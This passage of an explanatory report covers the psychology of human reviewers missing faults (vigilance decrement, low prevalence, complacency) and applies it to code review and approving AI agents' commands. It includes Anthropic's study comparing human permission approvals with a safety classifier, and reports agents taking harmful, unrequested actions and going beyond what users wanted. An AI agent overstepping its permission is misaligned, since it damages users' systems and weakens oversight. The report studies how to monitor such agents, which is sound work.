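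Each participant reviewed code with one of two vulnerabilities, assigned at random. Both came from failing to check user input. Eighty people reviewed a version that pasted the employee number, unchecked, into a database query. An attacker could enter query language instead of a number, and the database would run it. This flaw, called SQL injection, is a standard example in security textbooks. The other 66 reviewed a version that accepted a quantity without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative number. Few people have seen a well-known example of this second flaw. Both versions also contained an ordinary bug that appeared only in an unusual case.

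After the first review, participants answered questions about their knowledge of security. The researchers then told them that the code contained a vulnerability, but not what kind or where, and let those who had missed it look again.

| Vulnerability | Found in the first review | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 13 of the remaining 28 (46%) | 15 of 80 (19%) |
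| Unchecked quantity | 14 of 66 (21%) | 7 of the remaining 52 (13%) | 45 of 66 (68%) |

The warning gives a rough test of why people missed the fault. It contained no information about input checks, so a reviewer who found the fault afterwards must already have known enough to recognise it. By this test, inattention explains nearly half of the initial misses for SQL injection, but only about one in eight for the unchecked quantity. The participants' own accounts mostly agree with this. In thirteen explanations for finding SQL injection late, participants mentioned needing a reminder to think about security.

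The most serious weakness of the test is that no group took a second look without a warning. Some of the 20 people who found the fault late might have found it simply by reading the code again, or because of the security questions in between. Besides directing attention, the warning told people that there was definitely something to find, which gave them a reason to search longer and to report weaker suspicions. In three explanations for finding SQL injection late, people said they had seen the problem the first time but were not sure that it counted. They had a cautious criterion for reporting faults, as Nartker and colleagues would predict, and were not blind to this one.

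Missing the fault after the warning doesn't prove ignorance either. Participants who never found the unchecked quantity blamed a lack of attention (10 mentions) or a focus on other aspects of the code (9) more often than a lack of knowledge or experience (6). People may prefer to call a mistake carelessness, particularly after seeing the answer. But the warning that "there is a vulnerability" was also quite possibly too vague to make participants think about negative numbers. The experiment didn't track eye movements, so it can't rule out that some participants skipped the faulty line in the first review.

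### Asking for security from the start

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had each person review the code only once, which avoided the problem of the second look. Their 150 participants, most of them software engineers, read 160 lines of Java for registering users of a web service. The code had two vulnerabilities. The first was much like the sign-up example above. When the database reported an error, the program logged a query containing the user's email address and unencrypted password. The second was the use of MD5 to protect stored passwords. MD5 is an old method of scrambling data that attackers can now break quickly.

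The researchers assigned participants at random to four groups. One received no special instructions. The other three learned that the review was about security and read a definition of a vulnerability. Two of those three also received a checklist, either a general one with 22 items or a tailored one with seven, all relevant to this code.

| Instructions | Participants | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
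|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Focus on security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Focus on security, with general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Focus on security, with tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Across all four groups, 37% of participants found the password in the log and 53% found MD5. These averages overstate detection in ordinary review, because 78% of the participants had security instructions.

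Braz and colleagues write in their abstract that asking reviewers to focus on security "increases eight times the probability" of detection, but the figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are hits divided by misses. Each participant had two faults to find. The three groups with instructions found 127 of a possible 234, so their odds were 127 to 107, or 1.19. The group without instructions found 8 of 66, so its odds were 8 to 58, or 0.14. The ratio is about 8.6. The probability of detection rose from 12% to 54%, a factor of four and a half. The 2021 experiment's claim that developers were "seven times more likely" to find SQL injection than the unchecked quantity also compares odds. The detection rates were 65% and 21%, a factor of three.

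A factor of four and a half is still a very large effect for a sentence or two of instructions. Because people were assigned to groups at random, the groups should have had similar knowledge of security, so most of the difference must come from what people looked for and how readily they reported it. The effect was clearest for the password in the log. The only person without instructions who found it worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about this mistake. Others in that group said they had been concentrating on things like structure and readability. Interruptions also made people less likely to find this fault, which fits the idea that finding it depends on attention.

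Knowledge mattered more for MD5. When reviewers given the plain security instruction still missed it, the usual explanation was that they didn't know enough. One participant with a checklist had considered MD5 and judged it a good choice, and telling such a reviewer to pay attention doesn't help.

The researchers could not distinguish any benefit of the checklists from chance. This is surprising for the tailored list, because its items pointed towards both faults, though some participants admitted that they ignored their list or read it only after the review. The groups were also small. For MD5, the tailored list's true effect could be anywhere from about 13 percentage points worse than the plain instruction to 28 points better, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful benefit.

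A bigger gap in the evidence is that Braz and colleagues do not report how often reviewers raised false alarms. Reviewers who know that a study is about security may simply flag more of everything. If their sensitivity had not changed, a false alarm rate of 1% would have had to rise to about 15% to produce the effect. That rise seems too large for extra flagging to be the whole explanation, but without the figures nobody can say how much of the effect was better detection. Most people who opened the online study also did not finish it, and those who did may have been unusually conscientious.

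### What naming one kind of fault may cost

Telling reviewers to look for security faults could make them miss other kinds. In 2010 Simons made a sequel to the gorilla video for viewers who were expecting the gorilla. They saw it but overlooked other unexpected events. In *But Did You See the Gorilla?*, Simons attributes this to their focus on watching for the gorilla. The result shows, at least, that knowing about one unexpected event did not prepare them for others.

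The 2021 code review experiment hints at the same problem. Seventy of the 146 participants missed the ordinary bug in their first review, and nobody who looked again after the security warning reported it. In eight explanations for missing the unchecked quantity, participants said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. They seem to have stopped looking once they had found something wrong. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a 2024 review, notes that radiologists who find one abnormality in an image can similarly become less likely to notice another. However, Braz and colleagues found no significant relationship between finding the ordinary bug and finding the vulnerability in participants' first review, so finding one fault does not always make people miss another.

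The 2022 experiment can't show how much the security instruction reduces detection of other faults, because the researchers had removed every other problem from the code. Even a small reduction could matter a great deal. Suppose that 10 of every 100 faults concern security. Going by the 2022 results, reviewers given the instruction would catch about four more of them. A fall of five percentage points in their detection of the other 90 would cancel that gain, at least if every fault counts the same. Many of those 90 would be ordinary slips, which a reviewer looking for ways to attack the program has no particular reason to stop at. In one of the test programs for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), for example, `<=` in place of `<` caused a timetable to merge back-to-back classes.

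For a company that has just lost customer data, the trade may well be worth it, since one leaked password file can do more damage than many timetable errors. To catch both kinds of fault, a company could give the same change to two reviewers with different instructions, or ask one reviewer to read it twice. Radiologists already do something comparable, because they have to report important findings unrelated to the reason for the scan. According to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, they train for this and may have separate search strategies for it.

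## Vigilance decrement: detection that falls as monitoring goes on

The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection as a period of continuous monitoring goes on. It takes time to appear, whereas change blindness and inattentional blindness can affect the first change a reviewer reads. For example, a reviewer might catch the missing equals sign in the refund rule at 9:00 but approve the same line at 9:30.

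Results show a vigilance decrement only if people catch fewer faults late in a session than early in it, and the late faults are no harder to see. A low hit rate alone is not enough. Exhaustion at the end of a long day also matters, but the term doesn't cover it. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review, describes ten trainee radiologists who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. Their preliminary readings differed seriously from the final ones in 2% of cases from the last two hours, compared with 1% of earlier cases.

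### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens for blips from German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. The longer they watched, the more blips they missed, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he published his first results in 1948. As Noyes describes in a short history of the subject, Mackworth had observers watch a clock-like device whose hand moved in single steps and report the occasional double step.

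They did this for two hours. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in the book *Workload Transition*. Other laboratories found falls as large or larger. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces three curves from experiments with about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one, and from around 70% to just over 50% in the other two.

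The same chapter reports that at least half of the decline in detection occurs in the first 15 minutes of monitoring, and all of it within 20 to 35 minutes. *Predicting Human Performance III*, an early analysis of vigilance experiments, describes the decline as rapid but small.

Mackworth also found that a telephone call or a half-hour break reduced or removed the decrement, and so did telling observers how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

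### Which tasks make the fall larger

*Meta-analysis of the sensitivity decrement in vigilance* (1995), by See, Howe and colleagues, pooled 42 studies from 1980 to 1992. For each of 138 experimental conditions, the researchers divided the change in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the session by a measure of the scatter in the scores. Klein and Feltmate report that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions. The average fall was 0.73, higher than the median of 0.55 because a few conditions had very large falls.

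The size of the fall depended on three features of the task. The first was the event rate, which is the number of items the watcher has to judge each minute, whether or not they are signals. The second was whether the watcher had to compare each item with a remembered standard, such as the usual brightness of a flash (a "successive" task), or had everything needed for the comparison in view (a "simultaneous" task). The third was whether the items differed physically, as flashes do, or in meaning, as digits do.

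The effect of event rate depended on the type of task and signal. For successive tasks with physical signals, the predicted fall grew from near zero at the slowest event rates to about 1.0 at the fastest. For simultaneous tasks with symbols, it grew from near zero to about 0.5. In the other two combinations, a faster pace made the fall slightly smaller, which no simple theory predicts.

Reviewing a diff is a simultaneous task with symbols, since the old and new lines are both in view. If these results apply to code review, sensitivity should stay steady when a reviewer reads diffs slowly and fall when changes arrive quickly. But the slowest pace in the analysis was about five items a minute, and few people review code that fast.

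The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not fall when signals stay in view. A changed line stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. Someone watching an agent's action log scroll past is more like Mackworth's observers, who had one brief chance to see each double step.

### Why detection might fall

Resource depletion theory is one of several explanations psychologists have offered. According to this theory, watching for rare signals is hard work and uses up a limited mental reserve. Sensitivity should therefore fall, most of all in fast tasks that burden memory.

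According to the underload account, detection falls because the task is monotonous. People have too little to do, so they become drowsy or start thinking about something else. If this is right, they should have periods when they miss even obvious signals, and a more demanding task should help.

In 2015 Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed a third account, resource control theory. It holds that people keep their full attentional capacity throughout, but more of it goes to unrelated thoughts because their control over it weakens or they decide that the task doesn't deserve it. Performance should get worse as their thoughts drift, but anything that brings them back to the task should restore it, even without a rest.

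Expectations may also play a part. People often begin a session expecting more signals than there are, and then adjust to what they find. Craig found strong support for this in 1978 when he analysed 30 published studies. It predicts a stricter criterion, with no loss of sensitivity. (Rarity also affects detection apart from time on task.)

The evidence doesn't clearly favor either explanation. Grier and colleagues (2003) point out that people rate vigilance tasks as high in mental workload on a standard questionnaire, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the tasks demand too little. But depletion theory doesn't easily explain the effect of Mackworth's telephone call, unless a short conversation can refill the reserve.

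Making the task harder has had mixed results. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, by Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, reviews experiments from 1984 in which people watched for pairs of digits that differed by no more than one. Their detection rate fell over time, but when the digits also had to add up to between 4 and 14, it rose over time. Other researchers then failed to reproduce the rise. Klein and Feltmate conclude that each explanation is partly true and that several causes often operate at once.

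### Lost sensitivity, a stricter criterion, or lapses

Hit and false alarm rates often can't show whether sensitivity has fallen or the criterion has shifted. This problem arises when false alarms are already so rare that their rate can hardly fall. Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that many reported losses of sensitivity are really shifts in criterion.

Suppose a monitor's true sensitivity (d′) is 4 throughout a session, but the response criterion (c) rises from 1 in the first half to 1.5 in the second. Hits fall from 84% to 69%, and the false alarm rate falls from 0.13% to 0.02%. If each half contains 100 items without a signal, the experimenter will probably see no false alarms in either. With the usual correction for zeros, measured d′ then falls from 3.58 to 3.08, although true sensitivity has not changed.

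Fraulini and colleagues (2017) rejected this argument on theoretical and methodological grounds. Klein and Feltmate accept that the artefact is real but think that dismissing every loss of sensitivity goes too far.

A watcher can also lapse, which means they stop attending altogether and either do nothing or guess. An experimenter cannot work out sensitivity, criterion, and how often the watcher lapses or guesses from just two numbers, the hit rate and the false alarm rate.

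McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, avoided this problem by using signals of varying strength. The share of "yes" answers plotted against signal strength is usually an S-shaped curve. A stricter criterion shifts the curve sideways, because people need a stronger signal before they answer "yes". A loss of sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses of attention lower its top, because people then miss even the strongest signals.

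They compared the curves of 99 young adults at the start and end of a visual task and found evidence of all three changes. Later work has supported the changes in criterion and lapses better than the loss of sensitivity. In *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2022) applied the method to data from 553 people and found that lapses accounted for the apparent loss of sensitivity. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) also attributed most of the decrement to the criterion and lapses in a preregistered replication, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*.

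A reviewer whose criterion for flagging a problem has become stricter will mostly miss doubtful cases. They might not question a `<` that may need to be `<=`, but still stop an agent that asks to delete the customer database. During a lapse of attention, the same reviewer could approve both.

These experiments used simple visual signals, whereas reviewers read symbols. Gyles and colleagues tested a task closer to reading a log. They told online participants to imagine monitoring a computer network for attacks. Every 1.5 seconds, a new screen showed four three-digit numbers, which averaged about 490 in normal conditions and about 510 during an attack, with a lot of overlap. One screen in five showed an attack.

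Gyles and colleagues analyzed 180 participants, whose hit rate fell by only about one percentage point over 12 minutes, a drop that could have been chance. Using a model fitted to the answers, they estimated that participants lapsed on 5% of screens in the first four minutes and 7% in the last four. Participants also got slightly better at judging the numbers, which partly hid the effect of the extra lapses. Twelve minutes is short, but the team's earlier visual experiments with the same share of signals had produced clear decrements.

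### A test on 1.2 million women's mammograms

In *In search of vigilance* (2013), P. A. Hancock argued that the experiments designed to measure the decrement produce it. The objection is plausible because laboratory observers usually watch for meaningless signals at a pace somebody else sets, and missing one harms nobody. Yet safety rules rely on these experiments. European airports, for instance, limit how long baggage screeners can watch without a break.

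Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested for a vigilance decrement in expert work. In English breast screening, two specialists separately examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for more tests. They work in batches, typically of about 35 women. If their vigilance falls during a batch, they will both be at their worst for the same women when they read in the same order, but if one reads the batch backwards, each woman near either end gets at least one fresh reader.

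A computer randomly assigned 37,688 batches to be read in the same order or in opposite orders. The trial included 46 screening centres, 360 readers and 1,194,147 women. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order, a difference of 0.01 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.04). Taylor-Phillips and colleagues designed the trial to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points, and the interval excludes a benefit that large.

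The first reader's odds of finding a cancer were almost the same at the 40th case in a batch as at the first. But the share of women this reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%, almost entirely because of fewer false alarms.

A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, so a decrement may not have time to develop fully. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, therefore used the same data to follow readers through up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. To estimate misses, they also counted cancers that came to light within three years of screening. They found no significant fall in detection, but recalls fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, after adjustment for the women's age and screening history, and the average time per case dropped from 74 seconds to 55. The researchers' preferred explanation is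 that readers kept the same d′ but adopted a stricter criterion and searched for less time.

"No significant fall" does not rule out a small one. The odds ratio in the 2024 paper implies that detection was about 4% lower by the 100th case, with a confidence interval from 11% lower to 2% higher. In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which the paper presents as partly contrary evidence, detection fell by 5% over the first 100 cases. The two results are compatible. Any loss of detection was small in both countries, and much smaller than the fall in false alarms (19% in Norway).

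The 2024 paper lists only three other studies of real work, and their results are mixed. A wartime report on radar operators found a decrement after 30 to 45 minutes, but a later study of 16 radar operators found none. Baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour detected as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20 minutes.

The mammogram readers had several advantages over Mackworth's observers. They chose their own pace and breaks, the images stayed on the screen, and a miss could be fatal. Each also read at least 5,000 cases a year. Code reviewers share some of these advantages, chiefly control of their own pace, so the laboratory drop in hit rate after half an hour may not apply to them. The trial is much weaker evidence about people who have to answer an agent's questions while doing something else.

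### One dangerous command among the permission prompts

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has studied that situation. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user to approve commands before it runs them. In "auto mode", a classifier (here, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block an action) makes most of these decisions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares user approval with auto mode.

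A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier.

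The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands the testers approved, and that the testers blocked 6 the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
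| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the hit rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they caught 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed.

Testers also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like a vigilance decrement, but the study doesn't establish one because the testers were writing code between prompts, not monitoring continuously. The decline may instead be habituation, a weakening response to something a person meets repeatedly.

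The early and late rates also come from different people, because each tester met only one dangerous command. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been people who click quickly, or may have had different tasks. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by comparing sessions of the same length and found the same pattern, but Anthropic reports no such check.

We also can't tell whether the testers lost sensitivity or became less willing to refuse, because Anthropic doesn't say how often they refused harmless commands. If they refused one harmless command in 1,000, their overall hit rate of 13.6% would imply a sensitivity (d′) of 2.0 and an extremely strict criterion (c = 2.1). If they refused one in ten, d′ would be only 0.2, so they could hardly tell dangerous commands from safe ones. Anthropic describes the commands as clearly dangerous, but what is clear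 to the people who designed the study may not be clear to everyone who has to approve a command, so we can't assume that most of the misses came from people not reading the prompts.

The absolute rates should also be treated with caution. The testers had no stake in the code, and people protecting their own files might well read more carefully. Anthropic also sells the product whose new default the study supports. The classifier's advantage is so large that neither point seems likely to reverse it, but it could be smaller in real work.

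Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* provides some separate evidence on the classifier's false alarms. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. These figures give a d′ of about 3.6, though 52 cases are few and Anthropic has changed the classifier since. Anthropic doesn't present the classifier as a substitute for careful people, and in both posts it advises human review when an agent is working on high-stakes infrastructure.

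Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, at least as severe as damage to a live production system, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. An AI model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

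Even testers who had seen few prompts approved about 83% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. If everyone had kept stopping 17% of them, the group would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143. The decline over the session therefore accounts for about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%. Breaks might prevent some of those 36 misses, but they would not be expected to prevent many of the others.

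Users' behaviour outside the experiment also suggests that the type of request matters more than the length of the session. They approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Sixty-two percent of users have turned off permission checks at some point or told the program to stop asking about shell commands.

These approval rates, like others, don't measure detection, and a user may reject a safe plan because they would rather do the job another way. Still, the 39% shows that people don't automatically approve whatever Claude proposes. A plan describes the user's goal in ordinary language, while a permission prompt often shows a technical command in the middle of other work. Plans also tend to come before the work starts, when the user is fresh, but freshness can't explain much of the difference if fresh testers approve five out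 of six dangerous commands.

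## Rare faults and trusted sources

Time on task explained few of the misses in Anthropic's study of permission prompts, so other causes must matter more. Dangerous commands are rare, they come from an agent that is usually right, and they appear in prompts that look like all the others. Each of these facts can cause misses in a different way, though people often conflate them.

The low-prevalence effect means that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants. Habituation, the weakening of a response with repetition, may have affected Anthropic's testers.

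Suppose an agent asks for permission to delete 163 backups when it should delete 140. A user who has rarely seen a bad command may read this one, find the number slightly odd, and decide that it is probably fine. A complacent user trusts the agent and doesn't read the command. A habituated user automatically clicks "approve" when this box appears, and might do the same if an unfamiliar program showed an identical box.

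An experimenter can vary the share of bad commands, the agent's track record or the number of prompts while holding the other two steady. In ordinary work, these factors change together. When an agent improves, faults become rarer, users trust it more, and they see longer runs of harmless prompts.

### How rarity affects a search

In the best-known demonstration, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered pictures that somewhat resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% of the pictures did.

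Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that many of these people had seen the target but pressed the wrong key, because after hundreds of pictures without a target they had already begun to press "absent" when they noticed it. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool, such as a hammer or a saw, among up to 18 toys, birds, clothes and vegetables. Only ten of them could press another key to reverse their previous answer.

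| Pictures with a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | False alarms, no corrections allowed | Missed, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 10% |

In the rarest condition, the group with the extra key at first missed 27% of the tools, then corrected nearly two-thirds of those misses. The timing of the other group's answers also suggests haste. They answered about a quarter of a second faster just before a miss than just before a hit, and they slowed down after a miss even though nobody had told them they had missed anything. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity has no effect on the error rate when people can correct themselves. This slightly overstates the result, because misses in the group with the extra key still rose from 4% to 10%, and ten people are too few to dismiss the rise.

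Wolfe and colleagues tried to slow searchers down by penalising fast answers, but misses stayed fairly high. Fleck and Mitroff replied that people may simply have waited before starting to search. Slips of the finger do not explain the results of eye-tracking studies, however. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, summarise those results as showing that people often miss rare targets because they never look at them, and that when they do look, they are more likely to mistake a rare target for something harmless.

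So hasty responses are probably one cause among several, and how much they matter depends on the task. Fleck and Mitroff's participants spent under three seconds per picture on average, which is closer to the pace of answering a permission prompt than of reading a diff. Reviewers can often withdraw approval of a pull request before the code is merged, but an approved command usually runs at once.

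### A stricter criterion, or a wandering mind

In the group that could not correct its answers, false alarms fell as misses rose. Calculating from the averages in the table gives a sensitivity (d′) of 3.7 in all three conditions and a criterion (c) that rises from 0.6 to 1.0 to 1.4. This suggests that people could tell tools from toys just as well when tools were rare, but wanted more evidence before saying a tool was present.

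Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, which pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The criterion was 1.8 standard deviations stricter in the low-prevalence condition, a very large difference, and sensitivity did not change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, since small studies found larger shifts than big ones did, a common sign that weak results went unpublished.

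Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when searchers learned after each picture whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback is nearly always "correct, there was nothing there", which reminds searchers how rare they are. Code reviewers get little such feedback, beyond seeing that most approved changes cause no visible trouble, so their shift may be smaller than the one measured in the laboratory. In some sorting tasks without feedback, the criterion moves the other way, and people start to count milder cases as the category becomes rare. Similarly, a reviewer who rarely finds real faults might start to flag minor issues such as variable names.

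Lapses of attention can look like strictness, as they can in vigilance tasks. Dewis and colleagues therefore interrupted 60 people as they searched for a letter T among Ls and asked whether they had just been thinking about something else. The target was present in 10% of displays for some participants and 50% for others. Participants' minds wandered more when targets were rare, at least on trials with a target, and those whose minds had wandered missed more targets. In most of the analyses, the target's frequency explained little more once the researchers had accounted for mind wandering.

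Dewis and colleagues are right not to conclude that mind wandering explains the whole effect. They did not control whose mind wandered, and some people may have reported being distracted because they suspected they had just made a mistake. But if lapses in attention account for even half of the effect, telling reviewers to be more suspicious would do little about that half.

Professional experience doesn't seem to protect people from the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) lists radiologists and airport screeners among those affected, and cites Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe's *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (2013) for breast screening. However, Fleck and Mitroff mention a large 2003 radiology study that found no significant effect of prevalence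 on accuracy.

### Rare emails and very rare weapons

A reviewer reads text and isn't told how many faults to expect. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested a situation closer to this in *Hacking The Human*. Participants did simulated clerical work with 300 emails that contained sensitive personal information, and 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails were attacks, depending on the condition. In the 1% condition, participants received only three attacks, and these were significantly more likely to succeed. Accuracy fell more and more steeply as attacks became rarer.

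An automatic filter that removes most attacks makes the remaining ones rarer, and the person behind the filter gets worse at catching them. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox". The same should happen to a programmer who reads only changes that an AI reviewer has already passed. Sawyer and Hancock also point out that an attacker could create these conditions on purpose. In code review, that would mean sending a long run of harmless changes before the harmful one.

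Faults may also be common overall while one particular kind is very rare. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2014) used millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage. Thirty of the 78 forbidden items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Some players may have noticed the rarest items but not recognised them, because they didn't know what they looked like. A reviewer who sees clumsy functions every day but a leaked password once in two years could also fail to recognise the password, having had little practice.

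### How strict a reviewer ought to be

Demanding more evidence before flagging a line isn't necessarily a mistake when faults are rare. If only one change in a hundred is faulty, a slightly odd line is probably fine, and a reviewer who flags every such line will mostly waste colleagues' time. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, set out the mathematics of the best criterion for a given goal, which here is to minimize the total harm from misses and false alarms.

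Put zero at the midpoint between the two bell curves, so that faulty changes centre on +d′/2 and sound ones on −d′/2. A change arouses suspicion x. Call the height of the faulty curve at that point f(x) and the height of the sound curve s(x). If p is the prevalence of faults, Bayes' rule makes the chance that this change is faulty proportional to p × f(x), and the chance that it is sound proportional to (1 − p) × s(x). Approving it risks a miss and flagging it risks a false alarm, so the reviewer should flag it when

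p × f(x) × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × s(x) × (cost of a false alarm)

Rearranged, the rule is to flag the change when f(x)/s(x) is greater than

β = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

For two bell curves of equal width, f(x)/s(x) equals e raised to the power d′x. It reaches β where d′x = ln β, so the ideal criterion is

c = ln β / d′

The cost of a miss is how much worse it is to approve a faulty change than to flag it, and the cost of a false alarm is how much worse it is to flag a sound change than to approve it. The next table applies the formula to a reviewer with d′ = 2.17, the sensitivity in the report's first worked example.

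| Prevalence of faults | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | β | Ideal c | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 86% | 14% |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 2.12 | 15% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 50 | 1.98 | 0.31 | 78% | 8% |

The hit rate falls from 86% to 15% even though the reviewer sees exactly as well as before and is making the right choice if misses and false alarms are equally bad. That assumption is unrealistic for most code. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the ideal hit rate at 1% prevalence is 78%.

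In 1,000 changes with 10 faults, the reviewer for whom misses and false alarms are equally bad catches 1.5 faults and raises less than one false alarm. The reviewer for whom misses are worse catches 7.8 and raises 80, or about 13 more false alarms for each additional fault caught. If a colleague takes 20 minutes to deal with each false alarm, the 80 take about 27 hours. That time is well spent on the stated assumption, because each miss would then be equivalent to losing nearly 17 hours, but the people answering the flags may disagree.

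The formula can also be solved for how much worse a miss must be than a false alarm to make a given criterion ideal. The reviewer in the original example had a criterion of 0.56 at a prevalence of 1%, which is ideal if a miss is about 29 times as bad as a false alarm. Whether that reviewer is too lenient depends on what the code does. In a bank's payment system, a miss is surely more than 29 times as bad, so the reviewer would be too lenient.

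By the same calculation, Fleck and Mitroff's searchers should have raised their criterion by ln 49 / 3.7, or about 1.05, when the share of pictures with a tool fell from 50% to 2%, if the relative seriousness of misses and false alarms stayed the same. They raised it by about 0.8, somewhat less than the ideal, so the low-prevalence effect in that experiment was not an overreaction to rarity. Any fault lay in the criterion they used when half the pictures had a tool. Fleck and Mitroff had told them to treat a missed tool like a missed weapon, yet even then they missed 10% of the tools and raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of the empty pictures.

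Reviewers can therefore catch more rare faults either by accepting more false alarms or by getting better at telling faulty changes from sound ones. Attempts to shift the criterion, for example with short bursts of frequent targets, rely on accepting more false alarms.

### Reliable automation gets less checking

A reviewer may judge a change by its source as well as its appearance, and may look less closely, or not at all, when the source has a good record.

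In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people monitor an automated system for failures while doing other tasks. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at detecting failures than people with the variable one. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently with either kind of system.

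The second result shows that the failures were not too hard to see, and that a steady system alone did not make people inattentive. They neglected it when they had other tasks. A programmer who answers an agent's permission prompts while writing code is in much the same position as the people with other tasks. Someone who reviews one pull request with nothing else open is closer to the people who only monitored.

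AI systems can look very steady to their users. To someone who has just seen twenty clean drafts from one of the models that Laban and colleagues tested, the model looks constantly reliable, even if its next draft is badly damaged.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, found complacency in both novices and experts and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

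Checking less is complacent only if the error rate warrants more checking, and few studies of reviewers establish that it does. Suppose that reading a change takes ten minutes, that a reader catches 70% of faults, and that a missed fault takes 1,000 minutes to repair. Leaving false alarms aside, reading saves time only if more than about 1.4% of changes are faulty (10 / 700). Skipping an agent's changes is then sensible if its fault rate is 1% but complacent if it is 3%. If a missed fault takes ten times as long to repair, the threshold falls to 0.14% and skipping is complacent at both rates. Reviewers rarely know either the fault rate or the repair time, so even a diligent reviewer can check too little.

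### Seven months of reviewing agents' pull requests

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for signs of such a change in real reviews. They used public records of pull requests that coding agents submitted between January and July 2025 to GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (a star is roughly a bookmark). They selected the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten of these pull requests each, 11,429 reviews in all. They then sorted the reviews into ten groups (deciles), from each reviewer's first to their latest.

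| | First decile | Last decile |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the pull request | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

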